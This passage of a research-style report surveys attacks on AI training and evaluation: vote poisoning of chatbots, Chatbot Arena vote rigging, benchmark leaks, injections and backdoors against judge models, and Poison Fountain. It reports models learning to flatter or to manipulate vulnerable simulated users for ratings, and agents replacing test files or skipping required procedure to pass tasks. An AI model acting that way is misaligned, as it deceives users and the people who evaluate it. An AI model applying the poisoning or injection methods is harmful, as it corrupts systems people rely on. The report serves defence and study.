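The difference between multiple choice and open questions matters more, because people rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, models poisoned by votes still answered open questions about the animal and the financial news much as before, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. For large amounts of data, the poster reports rates of 11% for the animal and 8% for the news.

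One likely reason is that the votes trained the model on what to do when a prompt supplies two answers. Someone who asks about the animal normally supplies neither, so the model has to produce the false claim by itself. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to choose the claim over one alternative. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports a similar gap with DPO. Its models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to what they wrote for new prompts. Medical models poisoned during pretraining showed the opposite pattern, with normal multiple-choice scores but more harmful written answers.

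Insecure code was the exception. The attacker promoted code that doesn't check whether it has connected to the genuine server, which could let someone intercept the data. The poisoned model made this mistake in 60% of its answers to ordinary coding requests. Hilel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a claim that contradicts what it has already learned. The code attack is more worrying for a company because the program still does what the user asked.

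The attack did not show up on TinyMMLU, a short version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. The researchers compared scores of 62.9% and 63.2%, a difference too small to measure reliably with 100 questions.

*LLM Hypnosis* states in its abstract that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO. With DPO, however, the reported effect on claims about the animal was only 11% in multiple-choice tests, much weaker than with KTO, and 5% on open questions. The researchers also tested DPO less thoroughly.

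### Could one user do this to a commercial chatbot?

A single user is unlikely to supply 10% of a popular chatbot's feedback, but may not need to. In the financial-news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false news 73% of the time. Hilel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, as with the gibberish backdoor in pretraining. They think clean feedback does little to cancel the attack because most of it is unrelated to the attacker's subject. But the 73% figure comes from multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show that 100 votes would change what a chatbot tells its users.

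In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million answers from the Meta AI chatbot, 100,000 of which had received a heart from a user. Two hundred forged hearts would be 0.02% of that dataset. An attacker would need 100,000 forged hearts, as many as the genuine ones, to reach 10%.

Most users rarely vote, which helps the attacker. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so someone who gave 200 hearts would match the number ordinary users give across about 200,000 messages. Han and colleagues also did little filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data. They relied on a separate safety reward to counteract harmful votes, but that reward might not penalise a harmless-looking falsehood about an animal.

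The attack would also be less direct at Meta than in the experiment, because the hearts were used to train a reward model. The attacker would face the same obstacle as a dishonest annotator, since the reward model can favour a false claim only if the language model writes it first. This should matter less for insecure code, which models sometimes write even without an attack.

Other production systems give votes less influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, because users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta also had a model that predicted thumbs-up votes, but used it only to help choose which generated answers to train on further. When selecting conversations, Nie and colleagues also removed very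 similar prompts and allowed no character to supply more than 3% of the sample. These rules were meant to keep the data varied, but removing similar prompts would also hinder an attacker who sent the same two-answer prompt hundreds of times, though the attacker could try rewording each one.

A company could set a similar limit for each account, which would force the attacker to open many accounts. It could also give a vote more weight when unrelated users agree with it. A third option is to ignore votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt. This would target the attack directly, because the attacker has to put the false claim in the prompt to get the model to repeat it. But it would also discard honest votes on tasks such as proofreading, where a good answer repeats much of the prompt.

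Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and say they contacted major providers about the attack. Their results show that votes can plant a coding flaw in a small model, but are much weaker evidence that one person could make a large commercial chatbot repeat an invented fact.

### When honest votes taught ChatGPT to flatter

Votes can change a model for the worse even when nobody is trying to attack it. Meta's users gave hearts to messages containing "bye" twice as often as to the average message. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn more hearts, the share of its answers containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye at every turn of a conversation. This version received 28% more hearts than the original, so a company that judged it by hearts alone would have considered it an improvement.

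A more serious case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

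In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) attribute more of the problem to the votes. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times* and report that the teams investigating the problem found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The model generally did well on the company's own test questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Those who received the new model seemed to like it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back every day.

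These A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of signal it had used in training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on such a test. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

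OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also too flattering, but OpenAI did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

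OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model early and give written comments, which can describe problems that a thumbs-up would hide.

A test for flattery may still miss behaviour that affects only a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes experiments in which language models trained on simulated users' votes learned to manipulate people to get better ratings, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. A company would therefore have to test conversations with such users separately.

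## Forged votes on a public leaderboard: Chatbot Arena

Users' votes also set the ranking on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Someone who forges votes can therefore move a model up or down the ranking without changing the model.

### From votes to points

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that people cast before seeing the models' names count towards the ranking. Arena stretches its Bradley-Terry scores to the scale of the Elo ratings used in chess. For two models that have met only each other,

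score gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

Suppose models A and B have met 10,000 times and each has won half. If someone then adds 204 forged wins for A, it has won 5,204 of 10,204 battles, or 51%, and leads by 400 × log₁₀(5,204/5,000), or about 7 points.

The top two models on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November were also seven points apart. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. Third and fourth place were tied at 1,512, and six points separated fifth place from tenth. In the category for software and IT services, the top two models were one point apart.

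That leaderboard is based on 9.2 million votes for 427 models, but the total gives less protection than it seems to, because forged votes for one model are diluted mainly by the honest votes on that model. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the rankings from spring 2026, lists about 12,000 and 13,000 votes for the two leading models, each with a margin of error of 6 points.

### Recognising an anonymous model

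An attacker on the real site can't choose which models appear and has to work out which is which. Arena discards votes on answers that mention a model's name, so the attacker can't just ask for it. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, instead used differences in how models word their answers. They sent the same prompts to 22 models outside the Arena site, collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt, and trained simple classifiers on the word counts.

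A classifier could tell a target model from the others more than 95% of the time when the prompts were well chosen. Answer length alone gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Collecting the answers to 200 prompts cost at most $440.

A company that wants to promote its own model can recognize that model's answers more easily than an outsider can, either by keeping a record of every answer the model gives or by hiding a statistical pattern in the wording that only the company can detect.

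### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues then simulated the attack on a copy of 1.7 million past votes, without casting any on the live site. Their attacker votes only when the target seems to be one of the two models, and otherwise moves on to the next battle. The table shows what some changes in rank required.

| Change in the target's rank | Forged votes | Battles the attacker went through |
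|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd, by voting against it | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The data included 129 models, so any one of them appeared in about one battle in 65. This is why the attacker had to go through many more battles than they voted in.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use battles that don't include the target model. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote on any pair can affect a third model's rank. In the simplest case, the attacker votes against the model ranked just above the target, and that model may fall below the target.

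Forged votes can also raise the target's score through a shared opponent. Suppose the target has won half of its battles against model B, which pulls their scores towards the same level. If forged votes raise B's score, the target's score rises too, because the same record counts for more against a higher-rated model.

With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who knew the models' names raised the target model by about 10 places on average by voting on every battle, compared with 4 places by voting only on battles that included the target. In another test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any battle. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

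Min and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, with 25 models whose names the attacker had to guess. Their classifier picked the right model about 79% of the time, and the target rose by an average of three to five places. They write that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but most of the gains they report took many more. The targets in their main tests were older, low-ranked models.

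### When two honest votes decide first place

The top rank can depend on very few votes even when nobody is cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, researchers at MIT and IBM Research searched past Arena votes for those that most influenced the rankings. Removing two of them, or 0.003% of the data, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview.

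In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python and once on a request for programming projects to put on a CV. Such upsets have a large effect on the scores. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that reversing 3 votes, removing 5 or adding 9 could replace the top model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes. A visitor can only add votes, and can't choose the pairs of models as freely as the researchers did.

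These numbers are so small because the leading models were almost tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also measured how many changes it took for a model to overtake its rival by more than the statistical uncertainty in their scores. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Rankings were also harder to change where the leader was further ahead. On MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 human comparisons, they had to remove 92 votes to change the leader. A few votes can therefore reorder two nearly equal models, but they won't lift a poor model to the top.

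### Making forged votes more expensive

Huang and colleagues told Arena's developers about the attack in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and the developers were adding log-ins and CAPTCHAs. To compare such measures, the researchers estimated the attacker's costs as

total cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of recognising the model

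Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays little beyond the $440 for recognising the model. Requiring log-ins makes each account cost money, and rate limits force the attacker to use more accounts. If each account could take part in only 100 battles, the attacker would need 450 accounts to complete the 45,000 battles required to move a model from second to first place.

Arena could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The researchers estimate that preparing a classifier for each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. But Min and colleagues trained a classifier that also worked on prompts outside its training data, so an attacker with a similar one could avoid much of that expense.

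Another defence is to look for users whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but misses one who follows the public ranking in those battles. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores and looking for users whose votes match the alterations. Larger alterations catch more attackers but also put more models in the wrong order. Min and colleagues found that when about 20% of the attacker's votes were normal, the detection rate for one of their attacks fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

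Discarding surprising votes doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Min and colleagues threw out every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, their attacks still raised the target by six or seven places. Such a filter would also remove many honest votes, probably including the two that decided first place between the GPT-4 models, and make strong models look further ahead than they are. Huang and colleagues conclude that defences can make an attack more expensive but can't rule one out, because a rich attacker could hire real people to vote.

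### Private tests and selective publication

A company can improve its position on Arena without forging a vote. Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and release only the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company tested 27 private versions. Some versions will score well partly by luck, so the highest score tends to overstate how good the model is. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

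Arena replied that this figure is unrelated to its own data, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in.

The size of the effect depends on how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of ten will be about 1.54 × σ above the average, so a gain of 100 points requires a σ of about 65. The critics had also entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1,069 and 1,054. Arena reports a margin of 27 points for the first score. If that is a 95% interval, σ is about 14, and the luckiest of ten identical copies would start out about 21 points too high. Luck alone would therefore explain only about a fifth of the simulated gain.

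The rest would have to come from real differences between the versions. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is reasonable as long as they release the model that earned the score. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

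The two sides also disagree about whether the private tests were fair. Arena points out that its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, when LMSYS (2024) announced them on its blog. However, Arena did not promise to state explicitly that developers may test several versions until it replied to the criticism. It says the option is open to everyone, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, whose research head co-wrote the critique. Even so, a large company has more versions to test. Another objection in the critique is that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in far more battles than others. Arena answers that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

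Private testing gives an advantage that the rules allow, so removing it means changing the rules. The voters behind those scores still honestly preferred the answers they chose. Forged votes change the score without reflecting anyone's preference, so they would be fraud even if the promoted model deserved its rank.

### Rules, money and bets in late 2026

Arena's rules still allow developers to test several private versions of a model. Critics had asked Arena to keep every tested version visible and to limit how many a company can submit at once. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, Arena instead shares the results of a private test with the developer and removes the model from the site. If the developer later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Under an earlier version of the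 rules, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, it did this only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time. A developer that launches a model early on Arena must now also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

Outsiders may now have less data to check the ranking with. In its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the 2026 rules commit to sharing only a portion of the site's data. Sharing less also makes an attack harder to plan, because the stronger of Min and colleagues' two methods needs the past votes.

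Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The extra votes dilute forged ones, but they introduced two biases that Arena now corrects for. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat.

Arena Intelligence owns the site and sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Surge AI, a vendor sharply critical of the leaderboard, reports that investors put $100 million into Arena at a valuation of $600 million. Its business gives Arena a conflict of interest, but that is not evidence that the company has changed any ranking.

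People with no connection to an AI company may also have a reason to cheat. On the betting site Polymarket, users can wager on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, and Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December will settle the bet. Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* lists a similar market for June that had drawn $1.85 million in trades. Forged votes would only have to last until the leaderboard is checked, just as a malicious Wikipedia edit only has to last until a snapshot is taken. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by the bot-detection company Castle, notes that the 2025 studies don't show what an attack would cost now. Outsiders can't work that out because Arena's published rules don't describe its current defences against forged votes.

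There is no confirmed case of someone changing the ranking with forged votes. Arena said in the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have won bets after voting with a script. People from the site replied that its protections would stop such an attack, but it's unclear from the exchange whether the votes counted. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because an attacker who mostly votes like everyone else would be hard to find.

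## Leaked test questions and compromised judge models

Most benchmarks use an answer key, a program or another language model to grade answers, rather than voters. Someone can produce a false score by training a model on the test questions or by corrupting the grading, and both also happen by accident.

Companies quote benchmark scores in press releases and investors use them to justify valuations, as Buntz (2026) notes in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that its results inform decisions about deployment and safety. An inflated score can lead a company to release or buy the wrong model, and a score that is too high or too low can mislead people about how far to trust a model.

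### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a share l of a benchmark's questions has leaked into the training data and the model answers all of those correctly. If its true accuracy is a, then

measured accuracy = l + (1 − l) × a

If 30% of the questions leaked and the model's true accuracy is 60%, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. It would rank above a competitor that scores 70% without the leak. Leaks help weaker models more than stronger ones, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only 3 points from the same leak.

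Developers usually search for leaks by looking for shared runs of text. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method finds exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a language model reword test questions until an overlap search no longer matched them, then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded questions. The table shows the models' scores.

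| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies | Reworded | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8% | 100% | 85.9% | 80.9% (Chinese) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 100% | 95.3% | Not reported |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 36.0% | 100% | 81.1% | 48.2% (C) |

GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval at the time, so a small model trained on reworded solutions appeared to be the better programmer.

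Yang and colleagues then tested the detection methods on three MMLU subjects, using 100 pairs of matching questions and 100 random pairs. A search for shared runs of ten words had an F1 score of 0.82 to 1 on exact copies and zero on rewordings and translations. A search that used an English-language model to compare the questions' meanings did well on reworded English but scored no more than 0.18 on Chinese translations. The researchers' own method uses a similar search to find the training examples closest to a test question, then asks GPT-4 whether each one is the same question. It scored 0.94 to 0.99 on rewordings and translations.

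When they ran it on public training sets, they found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a collection of exercises written by an OpenAI model. The training set of the mathematics benchmark MATH contained close variants of 79 of the benchmark's own 5,000 test problems. Nobody seems to have planned either leak, so a paraphrased test question in the training data is not proof of cheating.

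### Deliberate contamination

In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied developers who deliberately add test questions to their training data. They concluded from published descriptions of data preparation that most developers are probably honest but negligent, meaning they don't add test questions on purpose but do too little to keep them out. A dishonest developer might add the questions unchanged or reword them first to avoid detection.

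The researchers tried both approaches on five open models. They mixed half the questions from each of four benchmarks into ordinary fine-tuning data, either once or five times. With five copies, which made up 10% of the data, the original wording raised accuracy on the leaked questions by an average of 36 percentage points, and the reworded version by 13. These gains are smaller than those in the earlier study, which trained models on the reworded test sets alone and went through the MMLU questions 16 times.

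Accuracy also rose on the half of the questions that had not leaked, by 9 points with the original wording and 7 with the reworded version. The models may have learned the benchmark's format and typical reasoning. This result suggests that scoring only the unaffected questions, as some developers do after a leak, can still produce a score that is too high.

Dekoninck and colleagues then tried seven detection methods that need access to the model but not to its training data. Most check whether the model finds a question suspiciously predictable. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen questions, the best method caught 40% of the original questions when the model had trained on them five times, and about 12% when it had trained on them once. No method caught more than 7.5% of the reworded questions, and guessing would catch 5%. The researchers report that rewording can also defeat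 methods that search the training data itself, though it takes more care.

### Canary strings, memory tests and twin benchmarks

Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file that contains their questions. Developers can then search for the string and delete those files before training. This helps careful developers avoid training on the questions by accident, but only if whoever copied the questions also copied the string. A dishonest developer can remove the string and keep the questions.

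Another check is whether a model can reproduce test material from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a check on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem in open-source software. GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number alone.

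Recalling the tasks shows that a model was exposed to them, but not that its developers intended this, because the tasks come from public code that is commonly used for training. A model that can't recall a question may still have learned it from a paraphrase, which wouldn't teach it the original wording.

A third check compares scores on the benchmark with scores on a new one written to match its style and difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI built such a match for GSM8K, called GSM1k. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, and 1,205 remained after checks of their answers, quality and similarity to the original. The researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the new problem out of a group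 of five were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the twin, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap. The leading models of the time showed little or none. Chance moves a score of 80% on 1,205 questions by only about 1.2 points, so it can't explain the largest gaps. But even models with large gaps had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the twin but still solved more than half of the new problems.

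Leaked questions probably explain only some of this. Models that assigned higher probability to the original questions tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was just 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K questions but had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also overfit a benchmark by collecting similar training data, or by releasing whichever saved version of a model scores best.

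A twin can reveal the effect of reworded questions that text searches miss. But it may understate the damage, because training on leaked questions also raised scores on unleaked questions in the same style, which a good twin shares. The twin also has to stay private, but testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. None of these checks can establish intent, which would require evidence such as the developer's data-preparation code or internal messages.

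### A constant answer that beat real models

Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer, so many benchmarks use a judge model to grade responses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers also use judge models for safety filtering and reinforcement learning, where a bad judgement can affect more than a benchmark ranking.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three of these benchmarks in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. Instead of a language model, they submitted a program that ignored every question and always returned the same text. The judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

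| Benchmark | Questions | Constant answer | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Text that only praised itself or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge treated it as part of the question and answers it was meant to compare. This text won 76.8% of comparisons after adjustment for length. The researchers raised the figure to 86.5% by adding characters found by automated trial and error. They searched for these characters using questions from another public dataset, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have stopped them.

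This is prompt injection rather than data poisoning, because it leaves the judge's weights unchanged. Zheng and colleagues tried two defences against it. First, they published only paraphrases of the judge's form and kept the real one secret. With a small Llama 3 model as the judge, an answer designed for the paraphrases still had a 92.1% win rate on the real form. Second, they filtered out text with unusually high perplexity, setting the threshold to accept every answer from a reference model, but the filter did not consistently catch the cheating text.

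A person who read a few of the submitted answers would have noticed the fraud immediately. But the trick also worked when the researchers appended it to genuine answers from GPT-3.5, and a person skimming those might not notice it.

### A judge trained to favour one model

An attacker who can reach a judge's training data can plant a backdoor in it, just as poisoned preference labels can plant one in a reward model. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BadJudge*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to grade answers from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10% of its training examples to make it associate a trigger with high marks. They also trained the attacker's own model to include the trigger in every answer. The table shows the results on 80 questions with a rare word as the trigger.

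| What the attacker controlled | Average mark from clean judge | Average mark from poisoned judge | Share of answers given a 5 by poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.3% |
| Text and marks | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Text, marks and which examples to poison | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

An attacker with the most control could earn the top mark 81% of the time by poisoning 1% of the examples. That much control is realistic mainly for someone who trains the judge and persuades others to download it. The attack was much weaker in the first row, which is closer to the position of someone who posts text on the web. When the attacker controlled only the text, triggers based on writing style or sentence structure did not raise the average mark.

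The researchers measured clean performance by how often the judge gave ordinary answers the same mark as GPT-4o-mini. An unpoisoned judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time, and the judges poisoned with the rare word agreed slightly more often, so this check would not have exposed them. Some judges with other triggers agreed only about 24% of the time, a drop that a developer could notice. Having a second judge mark the attacker's model would have revealed more, because GPT-4o-mini gave it only about 1.6 on average.

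The same method worked on other kinds of judge. A poisoned safety filter classified unsafe prompts as safe 83% of the time, up from 45%. A model that ranks search results put the attacker's document first for 97% of queries, compared with less than 1% for a clean document.

The most successful defence was to average the judge's weights with those of another judge built from the same original model. In the strongest rare-word attack, this reduced the share of top marks from 93.8% to zero, even though the second judge was also poisoned. Further training on clean data reduced the share to 6.3%. Tong and colleagues think averaging dilutes the backdoor while keeping the skills the two judges share. Averaging also takes little compute because it needs no further training. They report these results only for the rare-word trigger.

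### Faulty answer keys and scoring code

A benchmark can give false scores even when nobody has attacked it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten benchmarks for agents and found that seven could misjudge whether an agent had completed a task. Seven also had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or fail despite having it.

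In τ-bench, for example, an agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests break the airline's rules, and the agent passes those tasks if it leaves the booking database unchanged. As a result, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Other errors made agents look worse than they were. Websites used in OSWorld, a test of computer use, had changed since its release, which lowered one agent's score on browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

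In 2026, a team at Berkeley built an agent to exploit such flaws. Buntz reports that it scored 100% on six of eight well-known agent benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

Agents may also take shortcuts unprompted. According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers have built benchmarks that measure how readily agents skip verification or tamper with the evaluation. The paper also cites a finding that in 27% to 78% of reported successes, agents reached the right result but broke the required procedure.

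Faulty tests can also make leaked answers more useful to a model. In its study of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model can pass such a test by remembering the original fix, even though a model that solves the problem independently fails. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without leaked answers.

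*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) explains that such mismatches can arise even when the task description and the grading code each look reasonable on their own. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best model had scored 80.3%, so even if it had solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix.

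Benchmark authors can catch many of these faults before release by running an agent that does nothing, which should score zero, and a known correct solution, which should pass. They can also keep the tests and answers where the agent can't reach them. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures how well agents exploit security flaws in websites. The original scoring code counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command hadn't run. This error alone had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

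## Searching the training data for poison: Poison Fountain and statistical filters

Benchmark authors can check a few hundred tasks by hand, but developers of language models rely on software to find bad documents among billions. Poison Fountain, a web service that drew press attention in January 2026, is an open attempt to get past that software by sending crawlers faulty code and false text. Its stated aim, quoted in Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026), is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major American AI companies.

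Participating website owners configure their servers to send requests from suspected AI crawlers to Poison Fountain, so the crawler receives a page of poison instead of the real page. The service generates a new page for almost every request, so a list of known pages would not help anyone recognise the next one. Its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect on participating sites automatically.

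According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, research on small amounts of poisoned data inspired Poison Fountain. But unlike the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, Poison Fountain's pages contain no trigger, so their share of the training data probably matters more than their number.

Landymore wrote in January that it was unclear how many site owners would join and whether AI companies could easily remove the poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dispute across 43 Reddit discussions of this and related tools. In 11, people claimed that the tools' output gets past filters, and in 16, people expected filters to remove it. The researchers then tested these claims.

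### What gets past the filters

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They called a document defective if it invented or misused a programming interface, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. By that standard, 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text was defective. One program recorded a value as missing exactly when it was present, and a fluent sports report named a baseball team that doesn't exist. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it doesn't show how much more often this code is faulty than ordinary code.

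The researchers ran the code through the curation pipeline of StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of a raw sample from GitHub, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the audited code that survived, 65.2% was defective, so the pipeline had removed almost none of the faults. Nearly all the code had valid syntax, and it referred to missing software libraries less often than real code did (3.0% against 10.0% in a curated collection). However, StarCoder2's developers take code from repositories rather than web pages, so someone would have to upload the poison to GitHub before it could enter such a corpus.

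For text, survival depended heavily on the pipeline. The table gives the share of documents that each of three public pipelines kept.

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Pages from the finished FineWeb dataset | 79.6% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

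The raw pages did badly partly because only 28.1% of them were in English. Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation, and most of what the pipelines removed had failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. That rule removes real documentation even more often. None of the pipelines removed the poison because of its errors. DCLM-baseline includes a learned quality classifier. On its own, that classifier scored 42.6% of the poison above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

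Poison from published attacks also passed the filters. Zhang and colleagues tested film reviews containing a trigger word, poisoned examples for a code-completion model, and the preference data from Rando and Tramèr's annotator attack. In every test, the survival rate of the poisoned documents was within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for their clean originals, and in one pipeline the poisoned preference data survived more often than the clean data.

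### From the crawl to a released dataset

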